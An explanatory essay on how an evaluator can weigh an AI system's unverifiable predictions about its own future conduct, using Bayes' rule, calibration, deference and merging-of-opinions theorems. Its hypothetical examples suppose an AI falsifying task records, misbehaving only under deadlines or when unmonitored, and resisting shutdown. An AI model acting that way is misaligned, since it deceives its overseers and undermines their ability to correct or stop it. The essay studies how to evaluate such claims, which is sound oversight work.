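# Evaluating an AI's claims about its own future behavior when they cannot be checked soon

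## Claims an AI makes about its own future conduct, and what trusting them means

A self-prediction is a statement by an AI system about what it will do. It may include a probability ("there is a 95% chance I would refuse"). The evaluator is whoever must decide how far to believe it, such as a developer about to release a model or a company about to let one work unsupervised. Evaluators usually have a record, which is the finite sequence of conduct they have observed so far, and it may be long. But they often have to settle on a degree of belief and make their decision before the conduct it depends on occurs.

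How hard it is to check an AI's claim about its future conduct depends on what the claim covers. An evaluator can check "I will refuse this request" against the next reply. Checking "I will falsify no record in the next 100 tasks" takes 100 tasks and someone to inspect the records. A single act of resistance would disprove "I will never resist being shut down", but no amount of good behavior would fully prove it. "I will hold the same values after retraining" is harder still to check, because it concerns a system that does not exist yet and because nobody observes values directly.

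### The parts of a claim

A complete claim specifies the system, the condition under which the claim applies, the behavior, the horizon (how far into the future the claim reaches, in tasks or in time) and the probability. Everyday wording leaves much of this unspecified. The table gives the most likely full reading of each example. In the table, "weights" are the numerical parameters adjusted during training.

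| Claim | System | Condition | Behavior | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will refuse this request" | the model in this conversation | the request as worded | a refusal | one reply | unstated |
| "I will falsify no record in the next 100 tasks" | these weights | tasks like the present ones | no false entry | 100 tasks | unstated |
| "I will never resist being shut down" | these weights, perhaps later versions too | a shutdown order, from someone entitled to give it | no resistance | unlimited | unstated |
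| "I will hold the same values after retraining" | a later version | retraining of an unnamed kind | the same values, by some test | from the retraining onward | unstated |

The system is the part most likely to change without anyone noticing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. A user who read "I will" from GPT-5.1 on March 10 was dealing with a different system in the same conversation two days later. Smaller changes count too. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally lowered the setting for how long GPT-5.2 reasons before answering, and restored the old level on February 4. It is unclear whether a claim by "GPT-5.2" covers both settings unless the claim specifies them.

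Even the name for an AI system can change. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) used "model" and "assistant" as near synonyms because its models play one participant in a conversation, the assistant. A year later, the new edition called the model GPT, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 edition also mentions that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, possibly without the user's knowledge, so a model can lose access to its own earlier claim while the user still relies on it.

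The shutdown claim can leave important details of both the condition and the behavior unstated. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what the developer Anthropic intends for its Claude models, asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may still express strong disagreement, but not through means such as lying, sabotage or attempts to escape monitoring. If someone has stolen the model's weights, the people giving orders are no longer legitimate, and the reason to support their oversight no longer applies. If Claude then resists a thief who wants to switch it off, it has broken the claim "I will never resist being shut down" but may have kept a claim limited to legitimate overseers. An evaluator needs to know beforehand which of the two claims the AI made.

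Leaving out a probability matters more the longer the period a claim covers. Suppose an AI falsifies a record in 1% of tasks, with each task independent of the others. The chance that it completes 100 tasks without falsifying a record is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 90%, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At any constant rate above zero, the probability that the AI never falsifies a record over an unlimited number of tasks is zero.

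### What developers ask of their models

Askell and colleagues list trying "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked" among the "broadly safe" behaviors Anthropic wants from Claude. They put it under honesty and transparency toward the people and organizations Claude works for, along with a request that Claude behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. That consistency helps make the predictions useful, because an evaluator can check them only against observed behavior. Accuracy there carries over to unobserved behavior only if Claude acts the same way in both cases.

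In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to try to predict its own behavior accurately. An honest attempt can fail because, as the constitution acknowledges, training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of it. Anthropic also reports that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later versions, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. When a later Claude predicts that it will not resist shutdown, it may therefore be describing how it is disposed to act or repeating a description of Claude from its training data, and the wording would be identical in both cases.

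OpenAI asks for nearly the same thing in its published statements. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That description covers forecasts of future conduct only by extension. An August update had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

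OpenAI also tries to make its models predictable by publishing how it expects them to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that default behaviors exist partly so that people can anticipate what a model will do. But the Spec has a known bias as a forecast, because OpenAI writes it to run up to about three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI also lists reasons why the models fall short of it. One reason, directly relevant to self-prediction, is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike those it saw there.

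Both companies are relying more on judgment and less on rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* aims for good judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address. Askell and colleagues also favor judgment over strict rules, and concede that this makes behavior somewhat less predictable. That seems to make a good self-prediction more valuable. Anyone can read a rule and work out what a rule-following system will do, but when a system weighs considerations case by case, its own forecast may be the most specific one available.

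### Conduct as a sequence, and three probabilities

Recording an AI's conduct as a sequence of 0s and 1s helps us describe belief in such forecasts exactly. A 1 stands for a task in which the AI behaves as it claimed it would, and a 0 for a task in which it does not. If the AI falsifies a record only in the fourth of five tasks, the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The 100-task claim means that the next 100 entries are all 1s, and "never" means that every entry in an endless sequence is a 1.

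Q is the process that actually generates the sequence. It might work like a biased coin, with a 0.98 chance of a 1 on each task. Or it might be a fixed rule with no randomness, such as 1 on every task up to the thousandth and 0 from then on. Nobody sees Q itself, and the evaluator sees only the entries so far.

P is the evaluator's probability over future conduct. Suppose the evaluator considers two hypotheses, that the AI is careful, with a 0.99 chance of a 1 on each task, or that it is sloppy, with a 0.90 chance. Before seeing any record, the evaluator gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, called the prior. The probability P gives to a 1 on the first task is then the average of 0.99 and 0.90, or 0.945.

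R is the probability that the AI announces. An AI might announce 0.99 for each coming task and 0.95 for a clean run of 100. These figures are consistent if violations cluster, although independent tasks would give the 37% above. If there is one violation per hundred tasks on average but only a 5% chance of any violation, the runs with violations must average about twenty each. So the probability for each task does not determine R, and the evaluator also needs to know how correlated the AI expects violations to be across tasks.

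As the record grows, the evaluator revises P by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H,

P(H | record) = P(record | H) × P(H) / P(record).

The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of what happened under that hypothesis. If the first twenty tasks are all 1s, the probability of that record is 0.99^20, about 0.82, under the careful hypothesis and 0.90^20, about 0.12, under the sloppy one. The probability that the AI is careful therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.87. P for the next task is now 0.98, but P for a clean run over the next hundred tasks is only about 0.32. If the twenty-first task has a falsified record, the probability that the AI is careful drops to 0.40, because a violation was ten times as likely under the sloppy hypothesis.

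This evaluator has no hypothesis in which the AI keeps honest records for 1,000 tasks and then stops, so it gives that possibility a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no record can raise this one above zero.

### Calibration, agreement and deference

People who say they trust a forecaster may mean that its past probabilities have matched how often the events happened (calibration), that its probabilities match their own (agreement), or that they would adopt its next probability as their own on hearing it (deference). One of these can be true without the others.

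A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which it gives probability x, a share of about x occur. An evaluator can check this once the outcomes are known, and experimenters have begun to do so for language models that predict their own behavior. But calibration alone can be of little use. Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks, 100 of them under a tight deadline, and falsifies the record in exactly those 100. If it announces a 90% chance of an honest record before every task, it is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the records are honest. Yet these forecasts don't help an evaluator who has time to audit only 100 records choose which ones. If the AI instead announced 100% for the ordinary tasks and 0% for the deadline tasks, it would be just as well calibrated, and the evaluator could audit the 100 falsified records.

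Agreement means that P and R are close. Suppose the evaluator and the AI use the same 500 test transcripts, all clean, and both forecast a 99% chance that the next task will be clean too. In deployment the AI meets deadlines that the tests never included, and one record in five turns out false. The two forecasts agree exactly, and both are 19 points too high. Some theorems give conditions under which two forecasters must come to agree as their shared record grows, but they guarantee agreement with Q, which is what the evaluator cares about, only if Q is in effect one of the two.

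Deference is a fact about how the evaluator would respond to an announcement. For an event A, such as a clean run over the next hundred tasks, the evaluator defers to the AI if, for every x,

P(A | the AI announces x) = x.

An evaluator who starts at 0.80 and moves to 0.95 when the AI announces "0.95" is following the deference rule. One who expects some overstatement and moves only to 0.85 is using the announcement as evidence without deferring. The rule covers only an evaluator who learns nothing besides the announcement; one who also has an audit report may reasonably settle on a different probability. An evaluator who defers expects the AI to be calibrated, but the AI may not be, and there may be no track record for the kind of event in question.

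Under Bayes' rule, an announcement should change an evaluator's beliefs only if some kinds of AI are more likely to make it than others. In the earlier example, the AI is equally likely to be careful or sloppy. If a careful AI would announce "99%" nine times in ten and a sloppy one three times in ten, hearing it raises the probability of "careful" to 0.75. If both kinds would announce it nine times in ten, the probability stays at 0.50. Training every version of a model to make the same reassuring claim therefore makes the claim uninformative, even when it is true. The deference condition leads to the same result. It requires the average of the announcements an evaluator expects, weighted by their probabilities, to equal the evaluator's present P(A). An evaluator whose P(A) is 0.80 and who is already certain that the AI will announce 0.99 therefore cannot defer to it.

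Askell and colleagues describe a similar standard for dependence on AI for information. They observe that we rely on doctors and encyclopedias without checking them, and that this is healthy as long as the sources are reliable and our trust is sensitive to whether they are.

### Deferring decisions

The condition P(A | the AI announces x) = x has a more general version, which philosophers call Reflection. It requires anyone who learns an expert's whole set of probabilities to adopt all of them. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is too strict because experts can be modest, meaning less than certain that their own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. Suppose the expert is "the AI's considered forecast, whatever that is", and one candidate gives only 0.7 probability to being that forecast. An evaluator who supposes that this candidate is the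 considered forecast must give that fact probability 1, and so cannot also adopt the candidate's probability of 0.7. Language models look like plausible cases of modesty, given Anthropic's admission that a model may have flaws it is unaware of.

One well-known fix is New Reflection, under which the evaluator adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too lax. In their example, adapted to this setting, the AI will either comply with its next shutdown order or resist it, and the evaluator gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the AI will comply, its forecast puts 0.8 on resisting, and if it will resist, its forecast puts 0.8 on complying. The evaluator knows that the forecast leans the wrong way in either case, and would lose every even-money bet by following it. Yet the evaluator satisfies New Reflection,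 because learning which forecast is the actual one reveals what the AI will do. Given that information, the evaluator's opinion and the forecast would both assign probability 1 to the truth.

Their own proposal, which they call Value, looks at decisions. To defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision whatever, to act on the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. More exactly, let each option have a payoff in each possible situation, and let a strategy S pick, in each situation, an option that is best by the probabilities the expert has there. The evaluator defers if the expected payoff of S, computed with P, is at least as high as that of any single option O:

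E_P(S) ≥ E_P(O).

The payoffs are always the evaluator's, so preferring to act on an AI's probabilities, in this sense, does not mean letting the AI pursue its own aims.

The difference from Reflection appears when the shutdown numbers change. The AI's forecast now gives a probability of 0.9 to complying if it will comply, and 0.8 to resisting if it will resist. Reflection fails because an evaluator who hears "0.9" can infer that the AI will comply, and so raises the probability of compliance to 1. But an evaluator who follows the forecast on an even-money bet of one unit wins in both situations, for an expected gain of 1, while an evaluator at 50-50 who bets without the forecast expects 0. The forecast is closer to the truth than the evaluator is in both situations, so it would be odd to call this a failure of trust.

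Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that on learning that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, one's own estimate should be at least t. For a single event, hearing "at least 90%" should leave the evaluator at 90% or higher. A modest expert can meet this condition, because learning that the expert leans a certain way should, if anything, move the expert further that way. Value is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own under every scoring method on which each forecaster expects its own estimate to score best. This second equivalence is a good part of the case for Value, because it shows that the practical and epistemic reasons for deferring are equivalent.

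This standard is still demanding. To deserve Value on all questions, an expert that is certain of something must also be certain that it is certain. An AI that announces a 100% probability for "I will comply" but allows that its considered probability might be lower does not meet the standard.

Few evaluators will want to defer to an AI about everything, and when they defer on only one question, the simple equation can fail even if the expert has no self-doubt. Dorst and colleagues give an example in a footnote with four equally likely situations. Suppose the question is whether the next hundred tasks will be clean, which is true in the first two situations and false in the others. The AI announces 1 in the first situation, 0.6 in the second and third, and 0 in the fourth. An evaluator who hears "0.6" knows the situation is the second or third and so should believe 0.5, which means the equation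 fails. But an evaluator who hears only "0.6 or more" should believe 2/3, which is above 0.6, and one who hears only "0.6 or less" should believe 1/3, which is below it.

Suppose unsupervised work gains 1 unit if the tasks are clean and loses 1.4 if they aren't, so it is worthwhile when the probability of clean tasks is above about 0.58. An evaluator who relies only on their own estimate of 0.5 keeps the AI supervised and gains 0. An evaluator who acts on the AI's figures lets it work unsupervised when it gives a probability of 1 or 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.15. Using the AI's figures is therefore better than ignoring them, even though one of them is inaccurate.

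An evaluator who corrects the announced "0.6" to 0.5 before deciding does better still, with an expected gain of 0.25. Value only compares acting on the expert's figures with acting on one's own prior opinion, so it gives no reason to skip a correction the evaluator knows how to make. The weaker principle is more useful for claims about conduct after retraining, where there may be no past cases from which to learn the correction.

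The theorems assume finitely many possible situations. A hundred tasks with two outcomes each make 2^100 possible sequences, which is a finite number, so the theorems cover the 100-task claim. They don't cover "I will never resist being shut down," which is a claim about infinite sequences.

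## When two forecasters must come to agree: the merging of opinions theorem

An evaluator and an AI can start with very different probabilities for how the AI will behave and update them by Bayes' rule on the same growing record. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the two sets of forecasts become nearly identical in the long run if, roughly, one forecaster did not initially rule out anything the other considered possible. The result covers infinite sequences of events, so it applies even to claims like "I will never resist being shut down".

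Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea behind the theorem to Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 worked it out in detail for sequences of events that each have two possible outcomes. De Finetti assumed that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Blackwell and Dubins later dropped that assumption, so their theorem also covers behavior that drifts or depends on what came before.

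### Absolute continuity and total variation

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Suppose an evaluator is certain that the next record will be honest, while the process that generates the AI's conduct has a 1% chance of producing a false one. The event "the next record is false" then has probability zero under P and 0.01 under Q, so the condition fails. If P gave this event any positive probability, even one in a billion, the event would no longer violate the condition.

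Over a fixed number of tasks the condition is easy to meet, because the evaluator can give every possible record some positive probability, but it is harder to meet over an infinite sequence. For example, one account might give the AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of violating its claim on each task, independently of the other tasks, while a rival account makes that chance 1 in 100. Every finite record is possible under both accounts, but the long-run share of violations is certain to be 1 in 1,000 under the first and 1 in 100 under the second. Each account therefore gives probability zero to an outcome that has probability one under the other, so neither is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

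The condition can also hold in only one direction. If an evaluator gives the first account a weight of 0.2 and the rival 0.8, then P gives every event at least 0.2 times its probability under the first account. The first account is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to P. But P is not absolutely continuous with respect to the first account, because P gives probability 0.8 to a long-run share of one in 100, to which the first account gives probability 0.

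Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasters give to any one event. For the next task, the two accounts are 0.009 apart (0.999 against 0.99 for good conduct). For the next 100 tasks, they differ most on the probability of a clean run (0.905 against 0.366), so the distance is 0.54. For the unlimited future, the distance is 1, the largest possible, because the long-run share of good conduct is 0.999 under one account and 0.99 under the other.

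### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

Let d_n be the total variation distance between the forecasts that P and Q give for everything after task n, once both have taken the first n entries into account:

d_n = the largest value of |P(A | first n entries) − Q(A | first n entries)| over all events A.

The theorem is that if Q ≪ P, then d_n tends to 0 with Q-probability one.

The events A include those with no time limit, and a small d_n means that the forecasts are close on all of them at once. This is strong merging. Weak merging requires the forecasts to be close only on events within the next step or a fixed number of steps. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) studies the two separately. "With Q-probability one" means that the set of sequences on which d_n fails to shrink has probability zero under Q,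 though it may be quite probable under P.

Both probabilities must also be countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an endless list of non-overlapping events add up to the probability that one of them happens. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) gives an example in which merging fails without this assumption.

If P ≪ Q also holds, both forecasters can be certain in advance that their opinions will merge. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) states the theorem in this two-sided form for people who start with different beliefs about a coin. After seeing enough of the same flips, they must give similar probabilities to every event about the rest of the sequence, such as heads coming up in more than half of the remaining flips.

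### The AI's account and a rival

Suppose an AI announces that it will violate its claim in one task in 1,000, independently each time. This announcement fixes R for every possible sequence. The evaluator thinks one violation in 100 more likely, and gives the AI's account a weight of 0.2 and the rival 0.8. After n clean tasks, Bayes' rule puts the weight of the AI's account at

0.2 × 0.999^n / (0.2 × 0.999^n + 0.8 × 0.99^n).

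| Clean tasks so far | Weight on the AI's account | Evaluator's probability that the next 100 are clean | Distance between P and R over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The AI's probability for the next 100 tasks is 0.90 throughout. The distance in the last column equals the weight still on the rival, because P is a weighted average of two accounts that are the maximum distance of 1 apart.

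A violation is ten times as likely under the rival account. If one occurs on task 501, the weight on the AI's account drops from 0.96 to 0.70, and about 250 more clean tasks are needed to restore it. Only the number of clean tasks and the number of violations affect the weight, as in the two-hypothesis example in Liang's notes. If the AI's account is correct, violations occur about once in 1,000 tasks, the clean tasks more than offset them, and the weight tends to 1. If the rival account is correct, about ten violations occur in 1,000 tasks, and the weight tends to 0.

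The distance can grow for a while, even on average. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, includes an example with five possible outcomes where the expected distance rises from 0.20 to 0.23 after the first observation, then falls to zero after the second. The theorem also gives no rate, so an evaluator cannot use it alone to determine whether 500 tasks are enough.

### Why the forecasts converge

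The proof in the QuantEcon lecture follows the ratio between the probabilities that the two forecasters give to the record. The two-account example shows how this works, with R in place of Q.

Because R ≪ P, R has a density Z relative to P. Z assigns each infinite sequence a number, and multiplying P's probabilities by these numbers gives R's. In the example, Z is 5 on every sequence whose long-run share of violations is one in 1,000, because R gives those sequences five times the probability that P does. Z is 0 on sequences with a share of one in 100.

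Nobody observes a whole endless sequence, so the evaluator can only estimate Z from the record. The estimate is the conditional expectation

Z_n = E_P(Z | first n entries) = R(first n entries) / P(first n entries).

It starts at 1, and reaches 1.91 after 100 clean tasks and 4.79 after 500.

Z_n is a martingale under P, meaning that the evaluator's expectation of its next value is always its present value. Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative martingale converges with probability one. Here the limit is Z, because the full sequence determines Z. Z_n therefore converges to Z with P-probability one, and also with R-probability one because R is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The limit is positive with R-probability one, because R assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which Z is 0.

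After n tasks, the density of R's forecast relative to P's forecast is Z/Z_n. This ratio tends to 1, and two forecasts whose density is 1 everywhere are the same. The exact relation is

d_n = E_P(|Z − Z_n| | first n entries) / (2 Z_n).

The top of the fraction tends to 0 while the bottom tends to a positive number. Since Z can be arbitrarily large on some sequences, the proof for the top caps Z at a high value, shows that the capped part's contribution tends to 0, and then raises the cap. In the example, the formula gives 0.04 after 500 clean tasks, which matches the table.

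### Agreeing with the AI and being right

Pomatto and colleagues point out that the theorem can describe either two people coming to agree or one person's forecasts becoming accurate. For an evaluator of an AI, each application requires a different condition. If R ≪ P, the evaluator will come to agree with the AI, with R-probability one. If Q ≪ P, the evaluator's forecasts will become accurate, with Q-probability one.

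An evaluator can easily secure R ≪ P by including the AI's announced account among the hypotheses and giving it any positive weight, provided the AI has announced probabilities for whole sequences. But the resulting guarantee covers only records that the AI expects. An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture shows how agreement can fail on other records. In terms of conduct, the AI treats every violation rate between 0 and one half as equally likely and rules out anything higher, while the evaluator treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so R ≪ P holds. The distance between their forecasts tends to 0 if the true rate is below one half, but to 1 if it is above, because no amount of data can move the AI to a rate it has excluded. In 40 simulated records of 3,000 observations, every distance ended within 0.004 of 0 or 1.

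Even when the two forecasters agree, they can both be wrong. Suppose the evaluator with two accounts is judging an AI that really violates its claim in one task in 500, a rate that matches neither the AI's account nor the rival's. The data will favor the AI's account, and its weight will tend to 1. P and R then agree about everything, and both give a probability of 0.37 to a clean run of 1,000 tasks, when the true probability is 0.14. If the true rate is one in 200, the evaluator instead becomes certain of the rival account and expects twice as many violations as there are. The favored account changes at a true rate of about one in 255. In both cases, more data makes the evaluator more confident but never corrects the error.

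Even an evaluator who considers every possible violation rate may not merge with Q. If the prior is spread smoothly over all rates, each exact rate has probability zero, including the true one. The event "the long-run share of violations is exactly one in 500" then has probability one under Q and zero under P, so the distance over the whole future stays at 1 forever. Two such evaluators can still merge with each other. QuantEcon simulates a pair who start with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89 for heads and watch flips of a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.65. The distance between them falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips, while each stays at a distance of 1 from the truth.

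This failure is harmless for many purposes, because the evaluator's forecast for the next task still converges to the right value. It matters for claims without a time limit. An evaluator with a smooth prior gives probability zero to "no violation ever", and still does after a million tasks without a violation. The evaluator can learn that such a claim is true only if its prior gives some probability to a violation rate of exactly zero.

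### What the condition asks of an evaluator

Essentially no condition weaker than absolute continuity is enough for agreement about the whole future. Suppose some event has probability zero under P and 0.1 under Q. P still gives it probability zero after every record that has positive probability under P. If the event is going to happen, Q's probability for it climbs toward 1 as the record grows, and so does the distance between the two forecasts. Merging therefore fails with a Q-probability of at least 0.1. Pomatto and colleagues prove the general result assuming that P gives every finite record a positive probability. Without that assumption, a record with probability zero under P could occur, and Bayes' rule would no longer determine P's next forecast.

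No evaluator can satisfy the condition for every possible Q. Any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s could be the output of a deterministic process, and there are uncountably many such sequences. P can give a probability above one in a thousand to fewer than a thousand of them, above one in a million to fewer than a million, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. Every prior therefore gives zero probability to some conduct, which an evaluator with that prior would be unable to learn.

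P would merge with any process whose probabilities a computer program can calculate if it gave every such process positive weight. This is possible because there are only countably many of them. But no program can compute the forecasts of a prior this broad, so an evaluator who has to produce numbers must use a narrower set of hypotheses.

Experience suggests which hypotheses to include for a familiar kind of system, but with a new model the evaluator has to think of them. Violations might come in clusters, only under deadlines, or only when the model detects no monitoring, or the pattern might change after some number of tasks. P must give positive probability to any long-run pattern that has positive probability under Q. Giving positive probability to each finite record is not enough, since even the two-account prior does that. The evaluator can check that P leaves room for the AI's account,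 but cannot check in the same way that it leaves room for the truth, because Q is unknown.

Doob also proved that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the true value of an unknown quantity, except for a set of values to which the learner's prior gives probability zero. Liang warns that this exception is less harmless than it sounds. If the learner starts out certain that the value is 0, the exception contains every other number, so the guarantee covers only the case where the learner was already right.

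Merging also applies only to what appears in the record. Suppose two evaluators read the same audit reports, and each gives a probability of 0.01 to the possibility that the AI falsifies records in a way the audits always miss. The first gives 0.50 to the AI being honest and 0.49 to it being dishonest in a way the audits would catch. The second gives these 0.02 and 0.97. After a long series of clean audits, neither believes in the kind of dishonesty that the audits would catch. The first evaluator is now 98% sure that the AI is honest, and the second is 67% sure. Both expect future audits to be clean, so further audits can't bring them closer to agreement about whether the AI is honest. The economist Muhamet Yildiz and co-authors proved a general result of this kind, that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how the evidence arises can leave people with substantially different beliefs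 after infinitely many observations. This seriously limits how far merging applies to claims about an AI's values, because values never appear in the record.

### Betting against forecasters who disagree

The 1962 theorem does not apply if neither forecaster's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, however slight the difference. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, gives the example of two forecasters who agree on everything except two events. Each forecaster assigns a probability of one in a million to one of the events, and the other forecaster assigns that event a probability of zero.

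Vovk's version replaces the condition with a bettor. Before every task, both forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future and must trade tickets at those prices. Each ticket pays 1 if a specified finite run of outcomes comes next. The bettor starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and may never go into debt. Large winnings against a forecaster count as evidence that its forecasts were bad. Vovk proves that the bettor has a strategy which guarantees that the forecasts converge in total variation or the winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit.

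The strategy exploits any gap between the two. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.905 to a clean run over the next 100 tasks, and an evaluator certain of the rival account gives it 0.366. For each forecaster, the bettor buys tickets that multiply the money staked by

√(b/a) / H,

where a is the probability that this forecaster gave to what happened, b is the probability that the other gave to it, and H is the sum of √(ab) over the possible outcomes, here about 0.82. After a clean run, the money held against the AI shrinks to 0.77 of its former size and the money held against the evaluator grows by a factor of 1.91. If there is a violation, the factors are 3.14 and 0.47. Either way, the product of the two holdings grows by 48%. If such gaps keep recurring, the product grows without limit, so the bettor must be winning without limit against at least one of them.

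This has two advantages for judging an AI. First, the winnings depend on what happens, whereas the original theorem, read as a statement about beliefs, only describes what one forecaster should expect. Second, the forecasts don't all have to come from one prior by Bayes' rule, which suits a language model because its forecasts on different days may be inconsistent with each other.

Agreement between forecasters still does not establish that they are right. The bettor profits from disagreement, so two forecasters who make the same mistake lose nothing to this strategy. Someone else would have to bet against them on other grounds. Vovk's 2018 results for next-step forecasts show that if two forecasters stay close enough together and neither ever gives a possible outcome probability zero, a bettor who can win without limit against one can do so against the other, which would discredit both.

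The whole-future result is purely asymptotic, with no bound on how long the bettor might need, and Vovk considers this a big disadvantage. The results for next-step forecasts do have explicit bounds. Vovk also extends the whole-future version to outcomes that nobody learns for certain, as when an audit is only probably correct. This extension requires that the forecasters already be approaching agreement on every finite run of outcomes. Otherwise each could repeat the same forecast forever, and the bettor could not win anything from either.

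### A proposal for text generators

A proposal posted on an AI alignment forum would use merging to bring people and text generators into agreement. Its author worries that people will deploy AI systems because they misjudge what those systems will do. Suppose a person can tell true statements from false ones quite reliably in ordinary text. If the generator's probabilities over texts matched the person's, the person could do the same with generated text, so generated text that seemed true would usually be true.

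No one can yet build such a match directly, so the author hopes learning will produce it. A child starts with very broad guesses about what might count as meaningful text and refines them by listening and reading, much as a language model starts with random weights and refines its guesses in training. If the same texts are possible under both starting points, and the child and the model learn from the same data, the theorem implies that their forecasts would converge.

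In this setting, a forecaster who agrees with the generator's probabilities is also accurate, because the generator writes the text by sampling from them. Agreeing with an AI's statements about itself does not guarantee accuracy in the same way. When a model is asked how often it will falsify records, the number in its answer need not match the probabilities from which it samples its later actions.

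The author does not know how to make the starting points agree, or how to check whether they do. The predictions of language models at the time had not merged with people's in any precise sense. The models were better than people at predicting the next word but worse than skilled writers at producing long, coherent texts. The theorem also requires both forecasters to see the same record, but a model trains on far more text than anyone could read.

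As a fallback, the author suggests seeking agreement only about simple features of a text, such as whether it seems true and whether it is true. These two features have only four combinations, and a person can easily give each one positive probability. The author has no theory for richer features and concedes that a deceptive model could defeat the scheme. Another difficulty arises when a system acts in the world as well as writing. People learn what to expect mostly by watching events they did not cause, so their forecasts may be wrong when an AI sets out to cause those events.

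## Agreement about the next step and agreement about the whole future

Under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, forecasts converge on every event at once, including events with no time limit, but the theorem requires absolute continuity. Many of an AI's predictions about itself cover only the next task or the next hundred tasks. An evaluator's forecasts can become accurate over such horizons even when absolute continuity fails, though how far ahead they are accurate then depends on the length of the record.

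### Three kinds of merging

Economists studying learning in repeated games worked out the weaker kinds of agreement. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) distinguished weak merging from strong merging in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky added a third kind, almost weak merging, which allows errors at rare times.

Let d_n(h) be the distance d_n from the previous section, restricted to events within the next h entries. With no limit on h, d_n(h) equals d_n. All three definitions require convergence with Q-probability one.

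| Kind of merging | What tends to 0 as the record grows | A self-prediction it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | d_n(h) with h unlimited | "I will never resist being shut down" |
| Weak | d_n(h) for each fixed h | "I will falsify no record in the next 100 tasks" |
| Almost weak | the average of d_1(h), …, d_n(h) for each fixed h | "My forecast for the next task will be about right on nearly all tasks" |

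A kind of merging covers a claim if the evaluator's probability for the claim ends up close to Q's.

*Merging with a set of probability measures* (Noguchi, 2015) cites a result of Lehrer and Smorodinsky that accuracy about the next step is enough for weak merging. This holds because d_n(h) is at most the sum of the next-step errors expected under Q over those h tasks. If each error is at most 0.001, a forecast for 100 tasks is off by at most 0.1. For 1,000 tasks the same bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. An evaluator interested in a fixed number of tasks can wait until the next-step error is small enough, but with any fixed error above zero, the bound guarantees nothing over a long enough series of tasks.

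Even disagreements that fade can add up. An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture has two forecasters who each predict a numerical score for every task, using bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose their curves for task m are centered 2/√m apart. After 100 tasks, the distance between their forecasts of the next score is only 0.08 and still shrinking, but the distance over the whole future is 1 and stays there. If the gap between centers is 2/m instead, the distance over the whole future is 0.08 after 100 tasks and tends to 0. The distance over the whole future tends to 0 exactly when the squares of the gaps have a finite sum.

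### A fair coin and a uniform prior

The standard example of weak merging without strong merging uses a coin. Suppose an AI truthfully claims to break ties between two equally good answers at random. Q is then a fair coin, where heads means the AI picks the answer listed first. The evaluator doesn't know the chance of heads, p, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

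After n tosses with k heads, Bayes' rule gives p a density proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The evaluator's probability of heads on the next toss is the average of p under this density:

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This formula, Laplace's rule, gives 1/2 before any tosses and 0.52 after 520 heads in 1,000. By the law of large numbers, k/n tends to 1/2 with Q-probability one, so the forecast does too, and P merges weakly with Q. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the same argument works for a coin of any bias.

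The distance over the whole future is still 1, as it is with any smooth prior. After any record of tosses, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2" has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P. More tosses make the evaluator's density taller and narrower around 1/2, but the area under it at that single point remains 0.

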